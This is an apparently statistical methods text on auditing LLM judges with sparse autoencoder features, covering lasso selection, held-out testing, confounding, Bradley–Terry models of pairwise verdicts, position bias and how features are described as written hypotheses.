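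The number of selected features can also be too small. On congressional speeches, cutting 4,096 features to 20 was the only step that lost predictive power. A run that asked for 100 hypotheses produced 33 that were significant on held-out speeches, compared with 15 from the run that asked for 20.

The package also offers two faster ways to choose features. One ranks them by the correlation between their activations and the target. The other uses a separation score, which is the average target value among the $N$ texts that activate the feature most strongly, minus the average among texts where it is inactive. Both look at one feature at a time, so they do nothing to prevent near-duplicates from being chosen together. (The documentation calls correlation the default in one place and the separation score in another, so users should set the method explicitly.)

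These two measures can rank rare properties differently. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1. Texts with one property, which occurs in half the texts, score 0.5 points higher on average than texts without it. Texts with another property, which occurs in 1% of texts, score 2 points higher. The correlations with the score are 0.25 and 0.20, so correlation ranks the common property first, while a simple difference in averages ranks the rare one first. The lasso on standardized columns behaves like correlation here, because the covariance of two standardized variables is their correlation. An auditor looking for rare but severe biases should therefore try the separation score as well, though its estimate for a rare feature rests on few texts.

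### Pass-or-fail labels

Some judges return a pass or a fail instead of a number. With $y_i = 1$ for a pass, the logistic version models the probability of passing as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_j z_{ij}\beta_j)}}$$

and minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\beta_j| .$$

Each coefficient is now a change in the log-odds of passing. The intercept $\beta_0$ carries no penalty, so it can match the overall pass rate. (Pairwise verdicts use almost the same formula, with changes that the next section explains.)

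Some coefficients are exactly zero for the same reason as before. When every $\beta_j$ is zero, a small step on feature $j$ improves the fit at a rate equal to the absolute covariance between the feature and the label, so the step lowers the penalized loss only if this rate exceeds $\lambda$. Squared error on labels of 0 and 1 gives the same rates at this starting point. This may be why using squared error for large classification tasks does not substantially change the results, as Movva, Peng and colleagues report in the notes to an earlier release of *HypotheSAEs*. They also report that it is faster.

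### Shrunken coefficients and misleading p-values

The lasso is better at selecting features than at estimating how strongly they are associated with the judge's scores, because its penalty shrinks the coefficients. In the example, the coefficient for headings shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15 and the one for refusals from −0.20 to −0.05. The headings coefficient is then three times as large in magnitude as the refusals coefficient, although its covariance is only 1.5 times as large. To estimate the size of the associations, the auditor can fit an ordinary regression without the penalty, using only the selected features.

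If the selected features' associations with the score are estimated on the same texts used to select them, the estimates tend to be too large. The lasso picks the features whose association with the score looks strongest in this sample, and part of that strength is luck. An ordinary p-value doesn't correct for this, because it is valid only if the auditor chose the hypothesis before looking at the data.

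Suppose an SAE has 1,024 uncorrelated features and the judge gives scores at random. About 51 features will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the auditor asks for 20 features, the lasso returns the 20 most strongly correlated with the scores, and typically all of them will look significant.

The problem remains even when some associations are real. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of an economist who tests about 10,000 features of survey answers, 100 of which really differ between two groups. Even if testing each feature at the 5% level finds all 100, it also flags about 495 of the 9,900 that do not differ, so roughly 83% of the discoveries are false.

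### Testing on held-out texts

The simplest remedy is to select features on one set of texts and test them on another. Because the held-out texts weren't used for selection, ordinary p-values computed on them are valid. The auditor still has to correct for the number of tests, but only for the selected hypotheses, not for every feature in the SAE.

In HypotheSAEs, Movva and colleagues had a language model mark each held-out text for the 20 written hypotheses, and then regressed the target on all 20 sets of marks together. They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Of the 60 hypotheses from three datasets, 45 passed. To pass, a hypothesis had to add something to the other 19, so a failure could mean that it was redundant and not that it was unrelated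 to the target. (The software's default threshold is looser, at 0.1 before the correction, so its counts are not directly comparable with the paper's.)

A held-out set only works if it is separate from the training data. Upworthy had reused some headlines in several experiments, so the researchers made sure that no headline appeared on both sides of the split. They also kept all excerpts from one speech together. An auditor whose data include several answers to the same prompt should keep those answers on the same side of the split, because they may share wording and content.

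The split leaves less data for selecting features, and marking the held-out texts costs a little money. Checking 20 hypotheses on 2,000 reviews costs $3.50, according to the package's documentation. An auditor can also test the activations directly on the held-out texts for almost nothing, but this checks only the feature, not the sentence describing it.

Repeated subsampling tests whether the lasso would choose the same features again. In this method, called stability selection, the auditor draws many random halves of the texts, runs the lasso on each and records how often it selects each feature. This can expose the arbitrary choices described above. If the lasso selects headings in some halves and bold text in others, each may fall short of a 90% cut-off even though the lasso selects at least one of them every time. The auditor should therefore count how often the lasso selects any feature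 from such a group. Even if the count is high, a held-out test is still necessary, because all the halves come from the same texts and share any chance patterns in them.

### Testing every feature

Carlson's own solution is to skip selection and test every feature, using a correction designed for very large numbers of tests. He runs each text through an open language model with an existing SAE and records whether each of the SAE's roughly 10,000 features is active anywhere in the text. Because the SAE doesn't have to be trained, a few hundred texts can be enough. His framework allows a separate regression for each feature, with the feature's presence as the outcome and the variable of interest as a predictor, alongside a few controls. In an audit, the variable of interest would be the judge's score. Predicting the feature from the score, instead of the score from the feature, makes no difference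 when testing only whether the two are associated.

Carlson controls the probability of making $k$ or more false discoveries, with $k$ chosen in advance. For example, an auditor might accept up to four false discoveries and require that the probability of five or more be at most 5%. Trying to avoid even one false discovery among 10,000 tests would miss many real associations.

The procedure finds its threshold by simulation. In each round, it multiplies every text's contribution to the test statistics by a random number, using the same number for all of that text's features. This imitates how the statistics would vary if no feature were related to the score, and it preserves the correlations between features. The threshold is the 95th percentile, across rounds, of the $k$-th largest statistic. If at least $k$ features pass, further steps may lower the threshold and admit more. A Bonferroni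 correction is usually stricter because it has to allow for the worst possible dependence between tests.

Carlson proves that the guarantee holds for large samples even when there are far more features than texts, provided that $k$ is small. He suggests checking a choice of $k$ with a placebo test. For a judge, this would mean shuffling its scores among the texts and counting how many features still pass.

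An auditor may care more about the proportion of false discoveries than about their number. Carlson shows how to turn a guarantee about the number into one about the proportion. Suppose that the auditor wants at most 10% false discoveries, that $k = 5$, and that 80 features pass. With 95% confidence, at most four of these are false. The auditor can then add the next four features in the ranking, because even if all of those are false, the total is eight out of 84, or 9.5%. Adding a fifth would raise the worst case to nine out of 85, which is over 10%, so the auditor stops at 84. If only 30 features had passed, four false ones would already exceed 10%, and the auditor would report no features.

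Carlson objects to filtering features by how well they predict an outcome, as the lasso does. Filtering narrows the search, gives researchers another choice to manipulate, and can discard a feature that has a large effect but explains little of the overall variation. For example, it could discard a property that occurs in 1% of answers and moves the score by 2 points. However, testing each feature separately can return five versions of the same complaint about staff. His approach seems most useful when texts are scarce. They rarely are in an audit of an LLM judge, because the auditor can usually buy more scores, and a held-out split is then easier to run and explain.

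### Confounding by topic, length or source model

None of these corrections deals with confounding. If headings are common in answers that the judge scores highly for other reasons, they will predict its scores on held-out texts too.

Movva and colleagues' results on congressional speeches may include a case of this kind. Among their significant hypotheses, use of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the most strongly associated with Republican speakers. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers and so handled much of the routine business. The association may therefore reflect which party was in charge rather than what Republicans believe.

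*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* deals with confounders that the researcher can name. These covariates divide the texts into groups, or strata, such as topics or source models. The method leaves the SAE unchanged and uses the covariates only when the lasso selects features.

One of the paper's methods is demeaning, which subtracts from each score the average score in its stratum and does the same for each feature, so that the lasso compares answers only within a stratum. Suppose a judge has scored 100 answers from each of two models, X and Y, and each model is a stratum. Model X uses headings in 80 answers and always receives an 8, while Y uses them in 20 and always receives a 6. Over all 200 answers, those with headings average 7.6 and those without average 6.4, a gap of 1.2 points. After demeaning, every score is zero and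 the gap disappears.

Even after demeaning, a large stratum can dominate the selection of features, a problem the paper calls stratum imbalance. If an auditor has 900 answers about travel and 100 about law, the travel answers will largely determine which features are selected. The paper therefore also weights each text by the inverse of its stratum's frequency, so that each legal answer counts nine times as much as a travel answer. This weighting adds noise, because half the total weight now rests on 100 texts.

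A further problem is sign reversal, where a property helps in one stratum and hurts in another. Headings might go with a score half a point higher in technical instructions and half a point lower in letters of condolence. If the two are equally common, the effects cancel, and demeaning cannot recover them. For this case the paper adds interaction terms, which are new columns made by multiplying each feature by each covariate. Let $C_p$ be the column for covariate $p$, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying every feature in a row by that row's value of $C_p$. The prediction becomes

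$$Z\beta + C\delta + \sum_p (Z \odot C_p)\,\gamma_p .$$

With a covariate equal to 1 for instructions and 0 for condolences, the coefficient for headings would be −0.5 and the interaction coefficient 1.0 before shrinkage, so their sum for instructions would be +0.5. The method ranks each feature by the largest absolute value among its own coefficient and its interaction coefficients. The $\delta$ terms account for differences in the average outcome between strata, and the method doesn't report them as hypotheses.

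The paper tested these methods on summaries of US bills, sorted into two collections, A and B, with known differences. In one set of tests, the methods had to find differences within three social policy topics. Within health, for example, A might contain bills on mental health and B bills on the drug industry. The methods were given each bill's topic if it was one of these three. All topics were equally common in the balanced version, while in the unbalanced version the social policy topics were a quarter as common as the others in A and four times as common in B. Another test reversed the differences between A and B for bills from after 2011. The table gives the average F1 score, which measures how well the texts that match a generated hypothesis coincide with those that match the true one, with 1 being a perfect match.

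| Selection method | Balanced topics | Unbalanced topics | Sign reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.394 | 0.230 | 0.362 |
| Demeaned lasso | 0.406 | 0.378 | 0.398 |
| Demeaned and reweighted lasso | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.335 |
| Lasso with interactions | 0.280 | 0.211 | 0.576 |
| Examples drawn from the true differences | 0.711 | 0.684 | 0.788 |

The method in the last row skips feature selection and gives the describing model examples of the right answer, so its result is roughly the best the other methods could achieve.

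With unbalanced topics, reweighting and demeaning together more than doubled the lasso's score. Some of this gain came from choosing covariates that gave social policy bills more weight. The covariates created four strata, one for each social policy topic and one for everything else, so reweighting raised the share of social policy bills from a half to three quarters. In the balanced test, where demeaning alone barely improved on the lasso, most of the gain must have come from this extra weight. The extra weight is useful to an auditor who already suspects that a judge treats legal questions oddly, but less relevant to one who wants to remove the influence of topic.

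Interactions clearly worked best under sign reversal and worst in the other two tests. They add a column for every combination of feature and covariate, so 32 SAE features and ten topics add 320 columns. Most of these are almost entirely zero, because an entry is nonzero only when the feature is active on a text that belongs to the topic. The paper cites earlier work suggesting that sign reversal is rare in practice, but for LLM judges, refusals are an obvious candidate, because whether a refusal is good depends on the request. Computing each feature's association with the score separately in each stratum would show whether interactions are needed.

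The evidence from real data is thinner. The researchers compared the demeaned and reweighted lasso with the ordinary one on congressional speeches and on transcripts of mathematics lessons, and asked experts to rate how helpful the hypotheses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Hypotheses that only the new method found averaged 3.10, against 2.50 for those that only the ordinary lasso found. Two experts rated each hypothesis, and the averages imply that there were only five from each method. In the lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with students' mistakes, and the covariate was how much they had to manage behaviour. The ordinary lasso produced a hypothesis about using language to enforce compliance, while the new method produced one about asking students to explain concepts to one another, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to know. In the speeches, procedural talk remained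 prominent with both methods, even though the covariate separated procedural speeches from those about policy.

Length needs different treatment because it has no natural strata. An auditor can group texts into bands of similar length, or regress the scores and every feature on length and run the lasso on the residuals. Regression removes only the linear relationship with length unless the auditor adds terms such as its square or logarithm.

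Controls can also remove too much. If model X always uses headings and model Y never does, demeaning by source model leaves no variation in headings, so the auditor cannot separate the effect of headings from that of any other difference between the two models. The auditor then needs new answers, such as some from X without headings. All of these methods also require someone to list the suspected confounders, even if the search began without a list of suspected biases. Omitting a confounder can produce a false hypothesis that passes every statistical test in this section.

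## Selecting features that predict pairwise verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise verdict doesn't grade either text. It records only which of the two the judge put ahead, so the auditor needs a model that turns the properties of two texts into a chance of winning. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, start from a positive strength $w$ for each competitor. A beats B with probability $w_A/(w_A + w_B)$, so a competitor with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 in 75% of matches. If $u = \log w$ is the competitor's latent score, the same probability is

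$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

In a sports league each team plays many matches, so the results can support a separate score for every team. In the data of Wedgwood and colleagues, each answer appears in only one pair. That would mean estimating 55,468 scores from 27,734 verdicts, and the best fit would push every winner's score towards infinity. The solution is to compute the score from the text's features. Let $z_A$ be the activations for text A, and let $\beta$ hold one coefficient per feature. With $u_A = \beta \cdot z_A$, the model becomes

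$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta \cdot (z_A - z_B)\big).$$

The model is logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. Leaving out the intercept makes the model symmetric, because swapping texts A and B flips the sign of the difference and turns a probability of 0.6 into 0.4. Two texts with identical features get 50% each. An intercept would favor one position even when the texts are identical, which makes sense only if the judge responds to their order.

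Adding the lasso penalty turns the model into a selection method. Write $d_i$ for the feature differences in pair $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge chose A and −1 if it chose B. The auditor minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1 + e^{-s_i\,\beta\cdot d_i}\big) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{M}|\beta_j| .$$

The product $s_i d_{ij}$ is the winner's value of feature $j$ minus the loser's. Features enter the model by the same rule as for pass-or-fail labels, except that half the average of this difference replaces the covariance. For example, if winners exceed losers on headings by 0.2 standard deviations on average, that feature can enter an empty model once $\lambda$ drops below 0.1.

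The auditor should divide each column of differences by its standard deviation, as with scores, but not subtract the mean. The model has no intercept, and subtracting the mean would effectively add one.

### Which studies fit this model

Few published pipelines fit exactly this model. The main analysis in HypotheSAEs comes close, since it subtracts the activations of two separately encoded texts. Movva and colleagues, in their study of human feedback, and Wedgwood and colleagues both run ordinary logistic regressions on the features of a difference SAE. They estimate each feature's effect in a separate regression with an intercept. Wedgwood and colleagues also fit all 32 features together, with a squared penalty, but only to measure how well the features predict the verdicts.

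They do fit a Bradley–Terry model explicitly in the supervised methods that they compare with the SAE. A small neural network computes a score for each answer from the embeddings of the prompt and that answer, and the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the verdict. The network has no term for position, so it cannot represent a judge that favours whichever answer comes second.

Explicit Bradley–Terry fits are more common outside work on text-embedding SAEs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on SAE features of a language model's hidden states. *DumbleDR* (2021) fits a Bradley–Terry model with a lasso penalty to people's preferences among data visualizations, and keeps only five quality metrics.

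Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use an LLM instead of an SAE to find features. They ask an LLM judge how two texts differ and which is stronger in each respect, then use a second call to group the answers into shared features. Each text has a latent score on every feature. If the first text's score exceeds the second's by $\Delta$ on a feature that the judge mentions, the judge names the first as stronger with probability $\sigma(\Delta + b)$, where $b$ captures position bias. They also assume that the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the texts differ a lot on it, so not mentioning a feature is evidence that the texts are similar on it. Because each text has its own scores, it must appear in several comparisons.

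### Position bias as an intercept

If A is always the text shown first, an intercept $\alpha$ measures the judge's preference for the first position:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta\cdot d).$$

Sports statisticians handle home advantage in the same way. Wedgwood and colleagues randomized the order of the two answers, so a judge unaffected by order should choose the second about half the time. All three judges chose it more often than that. The last column gives each rate in log-odds.

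| Judge | Chose the second answer | Log-odds towards B |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | 61.2% | 0.46 |
| gpt-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.12 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 52.1% | 0.08 |

With nearly 28,000 pairs, even Gemini's 2.1 points are far more than chance would produce. The human annotators' preferred answer was B almost exactly half the time, but this doesn't show that people are free of position bias, because the annotators voted before the researchers shuffled the answers.

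Suppose that Claude's intercept is −0.46 and that headings have a coefficient of 0.4 per standard deviation. When the two answers have the same features, A wins 38.8% of the time. If A has one standard deviation more headings, its log-odds of winning rise to −0.06 and its chance to about 48.6%. If B has the extra headings instead, B's chance rises from 61.2% to 70.2%. An answer shown first would need about 1.14 standard deviations more headings to have an even chance of winning.

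The true order effect is probably larger than 0.46, because the overall rate mixes close pairs with pairs in which one answer is clearly better. If half of the pairs favoured A by 2 log-odds and half favoured B by 2, a judge would need an intercept of about −1.0 to choose B 61.2% of the time. Judges' position biases therefore can't be compared well using rates from different datasets, unless the answers are about equally far apart in quality.

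*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports from earlier work that position bias is most pronounced when two answers are close in quality. A fixed intercept also reproduces this pattern. An intercept of −0.46 lowers the probability that the judge picks A from 50% to 38.8% when the answers are evenly matched, but only from 95.3% to 92.7% when A is ahead by 3 log-odds. So the judge doesn't have to give order more weight in close cases to produce the pattern.

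### Randomizing and swapping the order

Randomizing the order of the answers keeps position bias out of the feature coefficients. If one source model's answers always came second and had more headings, Claude's preference for the second position would look like a preference for headings. Arnaudo and colleagues use a single position coefficient for all features. They found that, with randomized order, the scores hardly changed when each feature had its own position coefficient.

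An auditor must shuffle the order of the two texts before the judge sees them. Movva and colleagues swapped A and B at random in datasets that were already labeled. This balances the data, but "A" no longer means the answer that the annotator saw first, so the intercept no longer measures position bias. An auditor working with existing verdicts should keep the original order in a separate column, equal to 1 if A came first and −1 if B did.

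Swapping goes further by having the judge evaluate every pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) applied this to 1,120 pairs of answers. The two verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Some of this inconsistency is noise, but a judge that chose at random would be inconsistent only half the time, so noise alone cannot explain the figure for Llama.

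The direction of the inconsistencies helps separate bias from noise. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined verdicts on pairs of text summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of these cases, and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent cases, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

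It is tempting to average the two verdicts and forget about order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, who collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges in both orders, show why this generally distorts the model. They write judge $k$'s log-odds of preferring text $i$ to text $j$ as

$$s_{ki} - s_{kj} + a\,b_k ,$$

where $s_{ki}$ is the latent score that judge $k$ gives text $i$, $a$ is 1 if text $i$ came first and −1 if it came second, and $b_k$ is the judge's order effect. Averaging the probabilities for the two orders is not the same as removing $b_k$ from the log-odds.

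For a text that is 0.4 ahead in log-odds, an order effect of 0.46 gives win rates of 48.6% and 70.2% in the two orders. Their average corresponds to log-odds of 0.38, close to the original 0.4. *BayesJudge* estimates a position effect of 2.35 towards the second text for Claude Haiku 4.5. If that figure is in log-odds, the win rates are about 12% and 94%, and their average corresponds to just 0.13. Averaging would therefore suggest that headings hardly affect this judge's verdicts, although the headings coefficient is the same as in the first case. Keeping the two verdicts as separate rows with an order column is safer, but both rows must then stay on the same side of any held-out split.

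Cai and colleagues also work out when the data are enough to separate the effect of order from quality. If X beats Y in their only meeting and X came first, either could explain the win. Showing the pair in both orders separates the two effects. So does adding a third text and comparing all three pairs, because the three differences in score must add up to zero around the loop, while three order effects of equal size cannot cancel. Most audit tables contain neither reversed pairs nor such loops, so a model with a separate score for each text could not separate those scores from the order effect. A regression on features avoids the problem because the same few coefficients apply to thousands of pairs in random order.

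Swapping doubles the number of calls to the judge. For estimating $\beta$, it is often better to use the second call on a new pair in random order, because this adds new text. Swapping is more useful when pairs are scarce or when the auditor needs a trustworthy verdict on each pair.

### Holding length fixed

Length is the other nuisance that these studies routinely handle. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit

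$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $y = 1$ means that A won, $z_j$ is the feature's activation in the difference SAE, and $\ell$ is A's word count minus B's. They standardize both predictors. A coefficient of 0.4 then means that one more standard deviation of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, between answers with the same difference in length. (The paper has the log-odds being multiplied, which must be a slip.)

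They treat the length control as optional, but it changes what $\beta_j$ measures. Concrete examples make an answer longer, so without the control, $\beta_j$ includes whatever the answer gains from the extra words. With the control, $\beta_j$ measures how much the judge prefers an answer with examples to an equally long one without them. The control suits an auditor who already knows that the judge likes long answers and wants to find something new. The estimate without it is closer to what a developer needs to predict how training on the verdicts would change a model, since training would reward the examples and the extra words together.

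As with scores, controlling for the difference in word counts removes only a linear effect of length. It treats 150 words against 50 the same as 1,150 against 1,050, although a reader would barely notice the second difference. The difference in log word counts is therefore a useful extra control.

### The Δ win-rate

Log-odds are hard to read, so both studies report a Δ win-rate. This is the change in the predicted probability of winning when a feature's sign flips from negative to positive, with length held fixed. For feature $j$, the auditor keeps only the set $I_j$ of pairs in which the feature is active, and replaces its activation with an indicator $D_{ij}$ that is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 if it is negative. The regression is

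$$P(y_i = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_j + \beta_j D_{ij} + \gamma_j x_i),$$

with $x_i$ as the standardized difference in length. For each pair, the auditor computes the fitted probability twice, keeping the pair's own $x_i$ both times: $p_i^{+}$ with the indicator set to 1, and $p_i^{-}$ with it set to 0. The Δ win-rate is the average gap between the two:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|I_j|}\sum_{i \in I_j}\big(p_i^{+} - p_i^{-}\big).$$

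Suppose that $\beta_j = 0.8$, $\alpha_j = -0.4$ and the answers are equally long. A wins 59.9% of the time when it has more of the property and 40.1% when B does, so Δ is about 20 points. Because Δ measures the change from B having more of the property to A having more, the property moves the win rate only about 10 points from 50% in either direction. A Δ of 20 points is easy to misread as a 70% win rate.

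Δ does not reflect how often or how strongly the feature is active. A property that matters in 1% of pairs can have a larger Δ than one that matters in half of them, so Movva and colleagues list each feature's prevalence beside its Δ.

Position bias also shrinks Δ, which matters when comparing judges. For the same feature, adding Claude Sonnet's intercept of −0.46 changes the two win rates to 48.6% and 29.8%, which lowers Δ from 19.7 to 18.8 points. An order effect of 2.35 would lower it to about 6. The reduction is small for the three judges in the table, but an auditor who included a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 would find weak preferences on every feature. Setting the order effect to zero before computing Δ would make the values comparable across judges.

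Wedgwood and colleagues compute a 90% bootstrap interval for each Δ. They resample the pairs with replacement, refit the regression, and recompute Δ. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles. About four of their 32 features are active in a typical pair, so an average feature is active in some 3,500 pairs and has an interval of roughly 3 points either way. The figures in the human-feedback study show 95% intervals, which are wider for the same data.

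These intervals are not ideal for comparing a judge with people or with another judge. Both evaluated the same pairs, so the choice of pairs affects both Δ win-rates. A better method would be to resample the pairs repeatedly, compute both values on each resample, and record the difference. The bootstrap also treats the features as fixed, so it leaves out the variation between SAE training runs.

### One feature at a time

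Wedgwood and colleagues describe Δ in their main text as the effect of a feature "while holding other features constant", but the formula in their appendix includes only one feature and length. If the analysis followed the formula, it did not hold the other features constant.

This matters when features are correlated. Suppose a judge's verdicts depend only on headings, and the answer with more headings wins 60% of the time, so the Δ for headings is 20 points. Suppose also that in 90% of the pairs where a bold-text feature is active, the answer with more bold text has more headings, and in the rest it has fewer. The answer with more bold text then wins 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the time. If bold text is fitted alone, its Δ is 16 points, even though it has no effect on the verdicts. A regression with both features would give bold text an effect of about zero.

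Correlation between features can also hide a preference. If a judge favors detail and penalizes hedging, and detailed answers usually hedge, both effects may look close to zero when each feature is fitted separately.

So each published Δ describes how answers with a property fare, including the influence of other properties that tend to accompany it. Several reported preferences may be the same preference described differently. Using human data, Movva and colleagues took the ten features with the largest separate coefficients in each of five datasets and fitted each set of ten in one regression. Of the 50 features, 47 remained significant. Most of these features therefore add information that the other nine in their set don't, though their effects may be smaller in the joint fit.

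Fitting all features jointly is not always better than fitting each one separately. When two features nearly coincide, the joint estimates of their effects depend on the few pairs in which they differ, and can be erratic. I would report both the joint and the separate estimates. The auditor can use large gaps between them to choose which features to separate in an experiment.

### When one score per text is not enough

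The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each text has one score, whatever its opponent, which implies that odds multiply. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, each with odds of 1.5, then X must beat Z with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time. An auditor can test this by taking three answers to the same prompt and having the judge compare each pair many times.

A judge may instead have cyclic preferences, as in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose text X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the texts equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, so a judge with strong preferences appears to have none. If the data contain no comparisons of X and Z, the model ranks X first and predicts that X beats Z 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

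Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind this example. When no set of scores can reproduce the preferences, the fit converges on the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average weights each comparison by how often it occurs in the data, so the coefficients depend partly on which answers the auditor happened to pair. The auditor can't detect this problem from an ordinary audit table, because no answer appears in it twice.

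Regressions on difference-SAE features are less restricted, since the SAE drops small differences. Suppose a feature is active only when two texts differ by at least 0.8 on some attribute, and X exceeds Y by 1.0 with Z halfway between them. The feature is active for X against Y but not for the other two pairs. If a second feature separates only Y from Z in this way, and a third only Z from X, positive coefficients on all three predict a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. The regression therefore may not correspond to any score for a single text. An auditor who wants such scores can encode the texts separately and subtract the activations.

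Movva and colleagues use tied pairs to train the SAE but leave them out of the regressions, so their win rates apply only to decided comparisons. If answers with a property win 12% of the time, lose 8% and tie otherwise, dropping the ties produces a 60% win rate even though 80% of the comparisons were ties. Fang and colleagues point to two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that include the tie as a third outcome. Wedgwood and colleagues recorded only a choice between A and B. A judge forced to choose between equally good answers may well choose by position.

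The Bradley–Terry model can give the same text different scores as an answer to different requests, so it allows effects that depend on the prompt. Such an effect violates only the assumption that $\beta$ is the same for every prompt, which interaction terms can relax, as they do in regressions that predict scores. When A is the answer shown first, a prompt property can also enter the regression by itself, and its coefficient measures how much the judge's position bias changes with the kind of request.

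## Turning selected features into written hypotheses

Suppose a regression gives feature 12 of a difference SAE a coefficient of −0.4. The auditor then knows only that the judge tends to reject answer A when feature 12 is positive, and still has to describe the feature in words.

### What the describing model reads

For WIMHF, Movva and colleagues draw five pairs of answers from the top 5% of a feature's values and give them to GPT-5 along with the prompts being answered. GPT-5 must first identify the most obvious difference between the answers in each pair, then name one property that fits all five pairs. The description must be short and concrete ("is helpful" is too vague) and must describe answer A. If every B discusses the environment and no A does, the right description is "does not discuss the environment". The description also can't use comparatives such as "more", so that it can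 apply to a single answer.

Wedgwood and colleagues give the same instructions to gpt-5.1 but choose the five pairs with the largest absolute activations, some of which may be negative. An auditor who samples this way should first swap A and B in the negative pairs. If feature 12 is the compliance feature from the running example, A would otherwise comply in some pairs and refuse in others, and no single description of A would fit them all. After the swap, the description is that answer A fulfils a sensitive request instead of refusing it.

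Neither study shows the describing model any pairs in which the feature is weak or inactive. In HypotheSAEs, by contrast, Movva and colleagues give GPT-4o ten texts from the top tenth of a feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth, and ask for a property that only the first group has. Weakly activating texts are harder to tell apart from the strong ones than random texts are. If the strong examples are restaurant reviews about refunds and the weak ones complain about something else, "complains about the restaurant" is too broad because it fits both groups. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* uses texts with zero activation as the contrast.

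The choice of strong examples affects how specific the description is. The texts at the very top often share something narrower than the feature. In a small set of Wikipedia articles, sampling from the top tenth can produce the description "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that responds to European leaders in general, so Movva and colleagues sampled from the top fifth instead. For a collection of bills, they sampled from the top half. They treat the right level of detail as a judgment call.

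They also tested variations of the prompt on 100 features of restaurant reviews, scoring each description from 0 to 1 by how well it separated texts that activated the feature strongly from those that activated it weakly. Listing the examples in order of activation, with the values, lowered the average score by 0.06 compared with showing them in two plain groups. Using ten examples instead of twenty lowered it by 0.03, while using fifty made no difference.

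The description depends on which examples the model sees, so both of Movva's studies generate candidates from different samples and keep the one with the highest fidelity. HypotheSAEs generates three candidates and WIMHF five. Choosing from three candidates instead of writing one raised the average score by 0.04, and going from three to five added only 0.01.

### Which way the hypothesis points

The sign of a feature's coefficient shows whether the judge is hypothesised to favour or disfavour that feature. A coefficient of −0.4 on feature 12 leads to the hypothesis that the judge disfavours answers that fulfil a sensitive request instead of refusing it.

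The sign of a feature in a difference SAE is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of its encoder weights, offset and decoder direction reverses every activation and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Another training run could therefore produce a feature described as "refuses the request", with a coefficient of +0.4, and the finding would be the same. Negated descriptions are also easy to misread. On LMArena, WIMHF lists "no sexual or intimate roleplay/descriptions" with a Δ win-rate of −14 points, which means voters favoured answers with such content.

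Many descriptions also contrast two qualities, and a coefficient cannot show which one affects the judge's preference. All three judges in the study by Wedgwood and colleagues tended to favour answers that focus on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" rather than on flexibility or uncertainty. The paper's abstract shortens this to a bias toward concreteness, but the judges may equally be favouring tradition or penalising uncertainty.

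### Checking a description against the activations

All three studies measure fidelity on held-out examples, which a second language model (the annotator) marks using only the description.

| Study | Held-out examples for each feature | Measure | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts | F1 score | keep the best of three descriptions |
| WIMHF | 300 random pairs with nonzero activation | correlation | keep the best of five, then drop the feature if the correlation is not significant |
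| Wedgwood and colleagues | 100 pairs with large absolute activations | permutation test | drop the feature if the association is not significant |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked texts that activate the feature strongly) and recall (the share of strongly activating texts that the annotator marks). A description that fits every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. The features selected in HypotheSAEs averaged 0.84. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with the hidden units of a small network trained to predict the outcome, the average was 0.64, slightly below the 0.67 for a description that fits every text.

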